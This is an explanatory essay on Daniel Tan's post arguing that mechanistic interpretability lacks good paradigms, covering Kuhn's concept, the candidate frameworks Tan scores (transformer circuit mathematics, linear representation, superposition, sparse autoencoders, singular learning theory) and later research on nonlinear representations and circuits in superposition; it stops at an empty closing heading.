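# Daniel Tan's "Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms": the argument, the candidate paradigms and what became of them

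## What does the post argue, and what does it mean by a paradigm?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Training produces these computations by adjusting the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the network does well at its task, so the people who trained it can see what it does without knowing how. Many AI safety researchers want to know how, because a model that behaves well in tests may do so for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Experiments in the field need little computing power and give quick results, so many newcomers to AI safety start there.

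Daniel Tan's *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* argues that mechanistic interpretability has no theory good enough to serve as a paradigm, a term Tan takes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The post appeared on 18 July 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers publish and discuss informal work. Tan was new to the field and was using the theories the post criticizes, trying to find the mechanisms inside language models with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few learned patterns.

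Tan described the post as a quick exercise in sharing rough thoughts, disclaimed expertise in some of the subjects, and asked readers to point out mistakes. A technical problem also kept Tan from reading the comments on the draft before publishing it. By the end of the year Tan had grown more pessimistic, and wrote in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024) that the field's best paradigms were "at best incomplete and at worst actively misleading". Tan based that verdict on about six months of work, including time in the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's training programme and a largely fruitless search for the mechanism by which a small Google model refuses requests. Tan also gave personal reasons for leaving, including a lack of mentors and motivation.

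### Transformers, features and circuits

These networks are mostly transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons then processes the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training fixes the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer acts. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they change with every prompt.

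A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent in its activations, such as the text being in French or a name having occurred before. The word has no agreed definition. Lawrence Chan, in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, admits to having no good one and knowing of none in the literature, and suspects that this causes many of the field's disagreements. Most neurons do not stand for a single feature. Chan reports an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Chan mentions neurons in image models that respond to both poetry and dice.

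A circuit is a part of the network's computation that carries out an identifiable task. Tan later called one circuit the most interesting yet found in a language model. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some of its attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

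### The argument

Tan starts from a common defence of interpretability, that it will lead to a "grand unifying theory" of deep learning, and that people with this understanding could design architectures and training methods that produce safe networks. Tan names four researchers as supporters. Richard Ngo expects "big breakthroughs" towards a principled understanding of deep learning. Rohin Shah expects new "affordances" for alignment methods, meaning new things that people trying to make AI safe could do. Evan Hubinger thinks interpretability can reveal unknown unknowns, and Leo Gao values it for conceptual research because each experiment yields so much information. Only Ngo's version, as Tan quotes it, is plainly about a general theory. The other three could be right even if no such theory is possible, so much of the case for interpretability doesn't depend on finding one.

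Tan next argues that a unifying theory needs paradigms, because without them researchers cannot think correctly about the models they study. Tan then examines the leading candidates, chiefly a mathematical description of the transformer and two hypotheses about how networks store features, and finds that each falls short. The post concludes, more mildly than its title suggests, that incomplete paradigms are still useful and that their gaps show where to work next. Tan also grants that a practical safety researcher may find the discussion too pedantic, since a half-right theory would be good enough if it made models safer.

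Tan gives an example of this. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and "circuit breakers" are a training method that disrupts the internal states leading to harmful output. Tan thinks that neither would exist without earlier evidence that networks represent many things as directions, a hypothesis the post later criticises. If that is right, researchers can get some of the safety benefits before they have the theory.

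### Why data mislead without a paradigm

Tan gives two reasons for the second step. One is that too many hypotheses fit the data. Kuhn observed that someone who knows how to do science but knows nothing about electricity could study electrical effects and legitimately reach any of several incompatible conclusions, depending on their earlier experience in other fields and on accidents of the investigation. Tan's example, an ancient guru who predicts the future from the stars, is weaker than Kuhn's because the guru is simply wrong. The early eighteenth-century electricians Kuhn describes in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science* were serious experimenters, and most read one another's work. Some thought attraction was fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others considered attraction and repulsion equally fundamental, and a third group thought of electricity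 as a fluid and therefore studied conduction. Each school could explain its favourite effects but had trouble with the rest.

The other reason is that researchers may lack the right concepts. Tan borrows a thought experiment from Lucius Bushnaq's comment on Chan's post. Imagine a model that monitors a physical system, and a direction in its activations that tracks the system's entropy, roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer can measure from outside. Entropy rises when the system warms up and also when two separate gases mix. A researcher who has not studied thermodynamics sees the direction respond to both, finds no connection between them, and calls the direction polysemantic, although it has only one meaning. Kuhn gives a similar example from history. Early accounts of electricity almost never mention that bits of chaff jump away from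 a charged glass rod after touching it, because the effect looked mechanical rather than electrical.

Bushnaq's example is hypothetical, so it shows how such a mistake could happen but not how often it does. It also proves a little less than Tan needs, because the imagined researcher lacks some knowledge of physics that even a complete theory of how networks represent things would not include. At most, such a theory would make the researcher slower to call the direction polysemantic.

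Tan turns to neuroscience for something closer to evidence, citing what the post calls a famous thought experiment about microprocessors. Jonas and Kording actually carried out the experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used a simulation of the early processor found in the Apple I and Atari's game console, which engineers had reconstructed from microscope images down to its 3,510 transistors. The simulated chip booted three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which stood in for an animal's behaviours. Since engineers know exactly how such a chip works, Jonas and Kording could apply standard neuroscience methods to it and check the answers.

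In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and tested whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to only one or two of the games, but they aren't dedicated to those games. They make up simple devices such as adders, which any program may use. A naive reader of the data might still conclude that some were Donkey Kong transistors, and the two call their own finding "grossly misleading". Some of the other methods did better. For instance, when they broke down the activity of the whole chip into a few components, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. They conclude that the methods reveal structure in the data without explaining how the chip processes information,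 which is a more qualified claim than Tan's remark that techniques like lesioning "completely fail".

These results carry over only partly to neural networks. Tan treats lesions as another name for activation patching, one of the main tools of interpretability, but the two differ. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The component stays in place and takes a value it produces on another input, and a well-chosen pair of prompts can isolate one function. Jonas and Kording name their inability to do this as a weakness of their experiment; the lesions might have meant more if they could have made the processor repeat one mathematical operation. Their numbers therefore do not show that patching fails. Their caution about interpretation still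 applies to patching, because someone who learns that a component matters for a task has learned where something happens but may still not know what. They also give the best support for Tan's point about concepts. They write that if we could guess the right structure, testing it would be reasonably easy; a scientist who understood binary numbers could look for an adder.

### Tan's criteria and Kuhn's paradigms

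Tan defines a paradigm as "an overarching framework for thinking about a field" and draws three criteria from Kuhn. The first is good epistemics, which means researchers have strong grounds to believe the framework, either because it explains the existing data very well or because it follows from other things they accept. The second is generality. The framework should hold accurately across seemingly unrelated cases, as Newton's theory of gravitation covers both planets and thrown stones. The third is open-endedness, which means others can build on the framework by finding practical uses for it or testing its premises in informative experiments.

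Kuhn defines a paradigm differently, as a piece of scientific work, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that a community of practitioners accepts for a time as the model for their own problems and solutions. According to *The Route to Normal Science*, the work must be novel enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to solve. Kuhn did not keep strictly to one meaning, and a Routledge guide to the book distinguishes three. The broadest is the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work, which Kuhn later renamed the "disciplinary matrix". Tan's "overarching framework" is closest to this meaning, though Tan scores only the theory in it.

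Of the three criteria, only open-endedness comes straight from Kuhn, who does not require a paradigm to meet the other two from the start. For Kuhn, a theory must seem better than its competitors, but it need not be true or proven, and it never explains all the facts. Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity became a paradigm while it still could not explain why negatively charged bodies repel each other, and Kuhn's examples of paradigms include Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe. A new paradigm can also be very limited in scope and precision, and its success is at first mostly a promise. In what Kuhn calls normal science, scientists work for a long time to fulfil that promise by measuring the important facts more exactly, bringing theory and observation closer together and working out how the theory applies to new cases. Newton's theory of gravitation,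 for example, left the strength of the force unmeasured, and a century passed before anyone built an apparatus that could determine it.

Tan's scores can't establish whether a framework is a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. A framework could earn full marks and still not be one if few researchers based their work on it, and a hypothesis with well-known gaps could be one if most of the field did. The argument can still stand as a complaint that the field lacks *good* paradigms, which is how the title puts it. To show that interpretability has yet to mature in Kuhn's sense, Tan would need evidence about what researchers in the field share, which the post does not offer. Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* draws on Kuhn to reach the opposite view.

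Tan also makes research before a paradigm sound more haphazard than Kuhn does, describing all of it as fact-gathering done mostly at random. Kuhn does say that early fact-gathering is much closer to random than later work. But his preface adds that each early school follows "something much like a paradigm", and some of these schools made real discoveries. Electricians who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which produced the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Franklin's success in explaining the jar then became the best argument for his theory. A partial and partly mistaken idea thus helped lead to the first paradigm, which fits Tan's own conclusion that incomplete paradigms are worth having.

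In a later chapter, *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn says that scientists usually do very little when a paradigm meets facts it cannot explain. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half of the observed motion of the Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth, but physicists kept the theory. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics. A crisis begins only when an anomaly seems to be more than another puzzle, perhaps because it touches something fundamental or because able scientists have long failed to resolve it. Researchers then try increasingly divergent repairs until few of them agree on what the paradigm is, but they abandon it only when they have another to replace it.

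On this account, a theory's failure to explain some things about neural networks is only weak evidence that it is not a paradigm. Open disagreement over fundamentals, such as what a feature is, is stronger evidence, but it could also mean that an existing paradigm is in crisis. Kuhn finds that research during a crisis looks very much like research before the first paradigm, though the disagreement in a crisis is smaller and easier to define.

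## Which candidates does the post weigh, and why does each fall short?

Tan gives each of the four candidates scores out of 5 for how well supported it is (epistemics), how wide a range of cases it covers (generality) and how easily others can build on it (open-endedness).

| Candidate | Epistemics | Generality | Open-endedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework for transformer circuits | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
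| Linear representation hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition hypothesis | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Singular learning theory | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Computational mechanics | unrated | unrated | unrated |
| Polytope hypothesis | unrated | unrated | unrated |

Tan knew the first three best, and asks readers to take the scores for singular learning theory "with a very large pinch of salt".

### The mathematical framework

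Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote the arithmetic of a transformer in an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. They worked at the AI company Anthropic. Their main result concerns how attention heads move information between tokens. Let xᵢ be the vector at the current position and xⱼ the vector at an earlier one. A head has four learned matrices, Q, K, V and O. It first computes a score for each position it could look at:

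sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ

A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then adds the following to the vector at position i:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (OV)xⱼ

An attention head's four matrices act only in two pairs, so researchers can study each pair separately. QᵀK, the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. OV, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from those positions and what effect that has.

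In a model with one layer of attention and no neurons, the two circuits become tables of token pairs, and Elhage and colleagues read "skip-trigrams" from them. A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the two make more likely, such as "keep … in mind". One table links the earlier token to the current one, and the other links the earlier token to the prediction, so the head can't link all three at once. If it learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The weights of real models often contained such mistakes.

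Tan takes off half a point for two gaps. The first, which Tan credits to Buck Shlegeris, is that skip-trigrams don't fully describe even these small models. A head's attention weights sum to one, so attending more to one token means attending less to the others, and earlier tokens can therefore interact. Shlegeris imagines a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. No single earlier letter helps to predict whether T or F follows Q, so skip-trigrams are useless here, but two attention heads can still solve the problem. If the string begins with A, the first head attends to C or D and writes the right answer. If it begins with B, that head attends to B and writes nothing. The second head does the same with A and B swapped.

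The other gap is layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector before each layer processes it. Elhage and colleagues left it out because they could fold all of it except a varying scale factor into the neighbouring weights. Tan objects that it matters in practice, for instance in setting how confident a model is in its predictions, but he regards both gaps as minor technical details.

Full marks for generality are harder to defend. The formulas for attention apply to practically any transformer, but the models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had at most two layers and no neurons. They made much less progress with neurons, and called this a major weakness of their work.

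Tan mainly objects that the framework describes a model at too low a level. Similarly, a biologist could not easily tell from a complete account of an animal's chemistry whether the animal has goals. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the framework's OV table for one attention head has about 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues concede that nobody could keep all this in mind. Tan also cites Jake Mendel, who argues in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that giving someone a matrix explains little if neither of you understands the structure in it.

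A framework that Tan considers insufficient gets 14.5 points out of 15 because none of the three criteria measures whether a theory describes models at the level of the questions people want to answer. Tan is in effect using this as a fourth criterion, and the post would be clearer if it scored the candidates on it too.

### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. The activation vector a is then a weighted sum:

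a = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the fixed direction for feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The classic example is word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that neural networks naturally represent features as directions, because most of their arithmetic is linear and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if it lies along a direction. Tan finds such arguments hand-wavy but accepts that researchers have found directions for a surprising variety of things, including truth, sentiment and geographical location.

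Tan also objects that networks contain nonlinear steps, so linearity probably holds only locally. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Elhage and colleagues agree that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and claim only that the network stores the results as directions. Better evidence comes from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), in which Black, Sharkey and colleagues multiplied all the activations in one layer of an image classifier by a constant. If direction carries the meaning and length only the intensity, the classifier's label should stay the same. Instead, the label for an image of a cougar changed to cheetah. Black and colleagues conclude that directions keep their meaning only within some normal range of activations, and that the hypothesis gives no way to tell where that range ends.

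The low score for generality has two causes. One is that "feature" lacks a definition. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. If any function of the input is a feature, arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car" count. If features must be understandable to humans, the definition excludes anything a network discovers that we don't yet understand. They lean towards the third, which defines a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. They admit that this is "slightly circular", and Tan thinks that any definition based on a model's own representations will be circular. Circularity is a problem because, if a feature is whatever a network represents as a direction, the hypothesis is true by definition.

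The other cause is that some representations have shapes that a list of separate directions doesn't explain. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that the language models Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months in the same way. The experiments used 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. A circle suits this arithmetic because adding two days is the same rotation wherever you start. A circle takes two dimensions, so no single direction can represent the day of the week. Each day can still have its own direction, but then the hypothesis doesn't explain their order. The smaller model GPT-2 also has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so finding a shape doesn't prove that a model uses it. Tan's other example, from computational mechanics, is the simplex,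 which is a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions.

Tan's biggest complaint is that the hypothesis rarely predicts anything. Researchers who find the direction they were looking for cite the hypothesis as the explanation, but those who find none can blame the data or the model, or decide that the concept was never one of the network's features. Tan gives the example of a network trained on the board game Othello, where researchers had trouble finding directions for black and white pieces but succeeded when they looked for the current player's pieces and the opponent's. They could keep the hypothesis by changing the list of features.

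### Tan's steering-vector study

Tan suspects that some of the evidence for linear representations is illusory, and bases this on an experiment. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 datasets, most of which target a single trait or opinion. Each item is a question with two possible answers, one of which displays the trait. They gave the model each question with each answer, recorded the activations at the answer token, and averaged the differences:

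v = average of [a(question, trait answer) − a(question, other answer)]

They then added v to the model's activations on new questions, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how strongly the model preferred the trait answer. The slope of this preference against the strength is the "steerability". A negative slope means steering has the opposite of its intended effect. They did this with two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b.

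For every trait, steerability varied widely between questions, which an average would not show. It was negative for some questions, meaning that the vector steered the model away from the trait, and in several datasets this happened on almost half of the questions. The answer format caused part of the variation. Although Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the trait answer was A or B, models were easier to steer towards A on some datasets and towards B on others. There was a similar bias with "Yes" and "No".

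Other results were more encouraging. When they changed the instructions in the prompt, a dataset's average steerability stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen (1 would mean the datasets kept exactly the same order). Steerability in one model also predicted steerability in the other, with a correlation of 0.77. In the post, Tan mentions only the discouraging results and writes that it is "quite common" for steering vectors to encode completely spurious factors. The study supports a weaker claim, since the answer format explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

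Tan and colleagues point out that their method can test the linear representation hypothesis. Any smooth function looks linear up close, so a direction that works on familiar prompts is weak evidence for the hypothesis, which requires the same direction to work everywhere. But when steering fails, they can only list possible reasons: the data may be poor, the model may not represent the trait linearly, or the model may represent what humans consider one trait as several. Tan's complaint about the hypothesis thus applies to Tan's own experiment, whose failure doesn't refute the hypothesis even though success would have supported it.

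### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis adds that networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied this in a toy model that squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it. Leaving out a constant term, the output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx)

where each column of W is the direction for one feature and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

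For example, three features in two dimensions can have directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the others, so WᵀW has ones on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else.

| Active features | x | WᵀWx | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Two | (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| Three | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

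With one active feature, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the reconstruction is perfect. Two active features are reconstructed at half strength, and three cancel completely.

Whether superposition helps depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how rarely they are active. Suppose each of the three features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. Exactly one is then active in about 2.9% of inputs, and two or more, the case where superposition fails, in only 0.03%. A network that gave two features a dimension each and dropped the third would fail whenever the third was active, which is 1% of the time, or more than thirty times as often. If each feature were active half the time, both designs would fail on half of all inputs, and superposition would have no advantage.

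ReLU is essential here. Without it, the loss includes the square of every dot product between two directions, so even negative interference increases the loss, and Elhage and colleagues show that such a model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Their trained networks behaved as this reasoning suggests. A network with two dimensions and five features to store kept only the two most important when features were always active. It stored four when features were absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when they were absent 90% of the time. Large models have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

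In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to several features. This would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as Lawrence Chan argues in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Chan trained four neurons to multiply two numbers, x and y. The network learned to compute roughly (x + y)² − (x − y)², which is 4xy, so its neurons respond to both numbers although there are only two features to represent. Chan still thinks that superposition causes much of the polysemanticity in real models. Tan agrees that the superposition hypothesis is probably right, but says that polysemantic neurons alone cannot establish it, and that toy networks trained on artificial data may differ from deep transformers.

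Tan gives superposition 4 for generality but the linear representation hypothesis only 2. These scores are hard to reconcile, because superposition, as Chan defines it, requires features to be directions and so can't hold where the linear representation hypothesis fails. The scores differ because Tan assumes superposition is true when scoring its generality. Tan makes the same assumption for open-endedness, where superposition gets full marks for inspiring research into how to separate the features and whether attention heads and whole circuits can also be in superposition. The circle of weekdays is a problem for both hypotheses. Apollo Research points out that, under superposition, almost any nearly perpendicular arrangement of the directions should work, which leaves the order of the days unexplained.

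### Do sparse autoencoders find features or clusters?

The remaining evidence for superposition is the success of sparse autoencoders. If activations are sums of a few directions from a much larger set, a second network might be able to find the set. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives a common version, which in simplified notation is:

f = ReLU(Ma + b)
â = Df + c
loss = |a − â|² + μ Σᵢ fᵢ|Dᵢ|

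The first line turns the activations a into a longer list f, and the second uses f to rebuild them. The columns Dᵢ are the learned directions. Training adjusts M, D, b and c to reduce the loss. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once, with the constant μ setting the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each entry of f and try to name what those texts have in common.

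Tan worries that these networks merely sort similar activations into clusters, which would also produce entries that are easy to name. An example from Mendel shows how this could happen. The post's version gives snakes and dogs the same traits, short legs and long tails, so here dogs have long legs and short tails instead. Giraffes have long legs and long tails. Suppose a model represents these animals with two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for long legs and one for long tails. The true features are the two traits, and a giraffe has both. If the autoencoder describes the giraffe with both directions, the sparsity penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If it learns a separate giraffe direction, halfway between the two, the penalty is only √2, or about 1.4. Learning one entry for each animal therefore gives a lower penalty. All three entries look interpretable, but none is active for every animal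 with a long tail.

Tan proposes comparing sparse autoencoders with k-means, a standard method that assigns each data point to the nearest of k centres. If k-means could describe activations as accurately and as sparsely, the success of autoencoders would be poor evidence for superposition. *SplInterp* (2025) shows mathematically that sparse autoencoders generalise k-means. Apollo Research adds a reason to expect clusters whatever the network is doing, which is that any good representation of meaning would put sentences about blue boats close to other sentences about boats and other sentences about blue things. Tan also warns that researchers may be choosing their most interpretable features to present.

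### Singular learning theory, computational mechanics and polytopes

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models in which many parameter settings give the same function. If a model multiplies its input by a × b, for example, it makes no difference whether a and b are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. The theory gives each region of parameter settings a score after n training examples, approximately nL + λ log n, and favours regions with lower scores. L is the average loss in the region, and λ measures complexity, which is lower when more of the nearby settings do almost equally well. A simple solution can have the lowest score while n is small, but loss matters more as n grows, so the favoured solution can change abruptly. Tan likes that the theory predicts such changes and is mathematically rigorous. But Tan knew of no tests on language models with more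 than two layers, and wanted more cases in which the theory predicted something surprising before anyone observed it. The theory is also difficult to learn, and it mainly concerns how training proceeds, while most interpretability researchers want to explain a finished model.

Computational mechanics studies what a predictor must keep track of to forecast a process as well as possible. For example, a process might switch between three hidden states and emit symbols that give clues about the current one. The best predictor keeps a probability for each state and updates all three after every symbol. The three probabilities sum to one, so each set of them is a point in a triangle. Tan cites work in which Adam Shai and colleagues found such shapes in the activations of transformers, and thinks it makes sense for language models to track hidden causes this way. However, Tan had not read enough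 to rate computational mechanics as a paradigm, and had not yet seen it significantly influence interpretability research.

The polytope hypothesis starts from the fact that a ReLU neuron is either on or off, and the boundaries between these states divide activation space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Inside each one, a network built only from such neurons computes a single linear function plus a constant, so directions should have stable meanings there. Black and colleagues see this as a way to repair the linear representation hypothesis, but the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. They acknowledge that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions and would need to predict more to justify the added difficulty. Tan calls the idea "very nascent" and leaves a proper discussion to a later post. His short description also conflates the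 regions in which a network is linear with the shapes, such as triangles and circles, that its representations form, although a network could have either without the other.

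## What has later research found on the questions the post left open?

Since July 2024, researchers have found several representations that a list of separate directions does not explain, and have shown that some common tests of sparse autoencoders are too easy to pass. They have made less progress on circuits in superposition and on practical uses.

### What do networks represent nonlinearly?

Tan asked for clear counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. One of the clearest comes from small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and stores everything in a single vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained such networks to repeat a sequence. The smallest ones marked an item's position by the size of its contribution to the vector,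 which gives the representation layers like an onion's. No direction picks out one position, because every direction crosses all the layers. Larger networks learned a separate linear subspace for each position, so the smallest networks may use layers because they are too small for separate subspaces.

Transformers can also store a quantity along a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to count the characters on the current line, compare the count with the length of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variation among them. The curve is a compromise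 between a single straight line, which could not keep so many counts apart, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would take up too much of the activation space.

The model uses this curve. Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model broke the line by replacing only the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count. They also explain how attention heads detect that a line is nearly full. A head's QK circuit rotates the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so the attention score is highest when the count and the width differ by a certain amount. This gives the matrices of the mathematical framework the kind of meaning Tan found missing, though only for one narrow task.

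A linear probe, a linear formula fitted to activations to predict some property, recovers the character count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985), even though the model's representation of the count doesn't lie on a line. A successful probe is therefore weaker evidence for the linear representation hypothesis than it seems.

Later work has complicated the post's example, the circle of weekdays. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles for calendar arithmetic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different method in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They showed this by copying activations between prompts. Activations from "6+8=" tended to make the model answer "February" to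 other questions about months, and activations from the August question tended to make it answer 14 or 114 to other sums. Copying activations from month questions into sums gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, and never gave a month. The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears only at layers 22 to 25.

The days-of-the-week circle may not be continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Adding a clock time to the prompt shifted a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size.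 In ordinary web text, the activations clustered around the seven days and left the gaps between them empty.

These results partly reconcile the best-known counterexample with the linear representation hypothesis, since seven separate states can each have a direction. Other concepts look more continuous. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations gradually from one colour or temperature to another, and the model's descriptions changed smoothly. They also saw smooth changes between weekdays. The choice of layer may explain the disagreement, because Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes when they intervened close to the output.

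The order of the days and months probably comes from the text that models learn from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months occur near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these associations, each row is then a copy of the row above, shifted by one place. The main patterns in any such table are sine and cosine waves. Simple word-embedding models, which give every word one fixed vector, learn the main patterns of this table, so month i, at angle θᵢ = 2πi/12, gets the vector

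(a₁ cos θᵢ, a₁ sin θᵢ, a₂ cos 2θᵢ, a₂ sin 2θᵢ, …)

The first two numbers trace a circle, and the later ones add smaller ripples because the constants a₁, a₂ and so on shrink. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings and in large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words vary with the season and still link each month to its neighbours.

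This partly answers Tan's biggest complaint about the linear representation hypothesis, that it rarely predicts anything, because researchers can use the newer theory to predict the shape from word counts. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries and derives the sphere on which language models arrange celestial objects, though in that case the discovery came before the derivation. Predicting a shape also doesn't necessarily explain what the model does with it, as the calendar arithmetic shows.

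Tan also hoped for a taxonomy of which concepts are linear and why, and the field still lacks one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that use the term and share Tan's doubts. There are already counterexamples to the claim that all features are linear, and no counterexample could disprove the weaker claim that some are. They propose testing one feature at a time. The researcher specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and the hypothesis holds if a linear formula recovers the feature with less than a stated error. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the representation.

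Their definition makes the hypothesis testable, but partly by dropping its claim about shape. Claude's representation of the character count would pass the first test even though it lies on a curve. Lee and colleagues also discuss why some things are linear. They point to evidence that models tend to represent a relation linearly if its pairs, such as countries and their capitals, often occur together in the training data. They consider it an open problem whether frequency is the cause, or the only cause.

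### Can circuits and attention heads be in superposition?

In theory, whole circuits can be in superposition, as Tan suspected. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) described a way to pack many small networks into a large one, and argued that the number that fits depends on parameter count rather than neuron count. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has about as many weights as 10,000 circuits of width 10, even though it has room for only 100 of them side by side. As with features, the circuits interfere, so the scheme works only if few are active at once.

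Some of the mathematics was wrong, because errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. A sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, changes the construction to fix this. For *Rotations in superposition*, researchers then set a network's weights by hand to carry out many separate rotations of two-dimensional inputs. One of them reported in a comment that the construction works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of circuits. If the same limit applied to the example above, only 40 circuits would fit, fewer than the 100 that fit side by side. In a layer ten times as wide, the limit would be 4,000, compared with 1,000 side by side. Superposition of this kind therefore fits more circuits only in wide networks, and the experimenter's laptop couldn't run networks wide enough to show much of this advantage.

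A construction also doesn't show that training would produce it. The theoretical designs generally need most weights to be close to zero, which limits interference. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network that learned to compute the logical AND of its inputs with dense circuits, in which most weights matter. Theorists may therefore have been studying a kind of circuit that networks don't learn.

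A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku gives some evidence for attention-head superposition, in which a model has more attention operations than heads. Gurnee and colleagues found that no single head can produce the whole curve of character counts, because one head's output doesn't vary enough. Many heads each add a piece, so a researcher who studied them one by one would miss the counting mechanism. To establish superposition, researchers would also have to show that the same heads do several other jobs. Whether real models hold whole circuits in superposition remains open.

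### Do sparse autoencoders find real structure?

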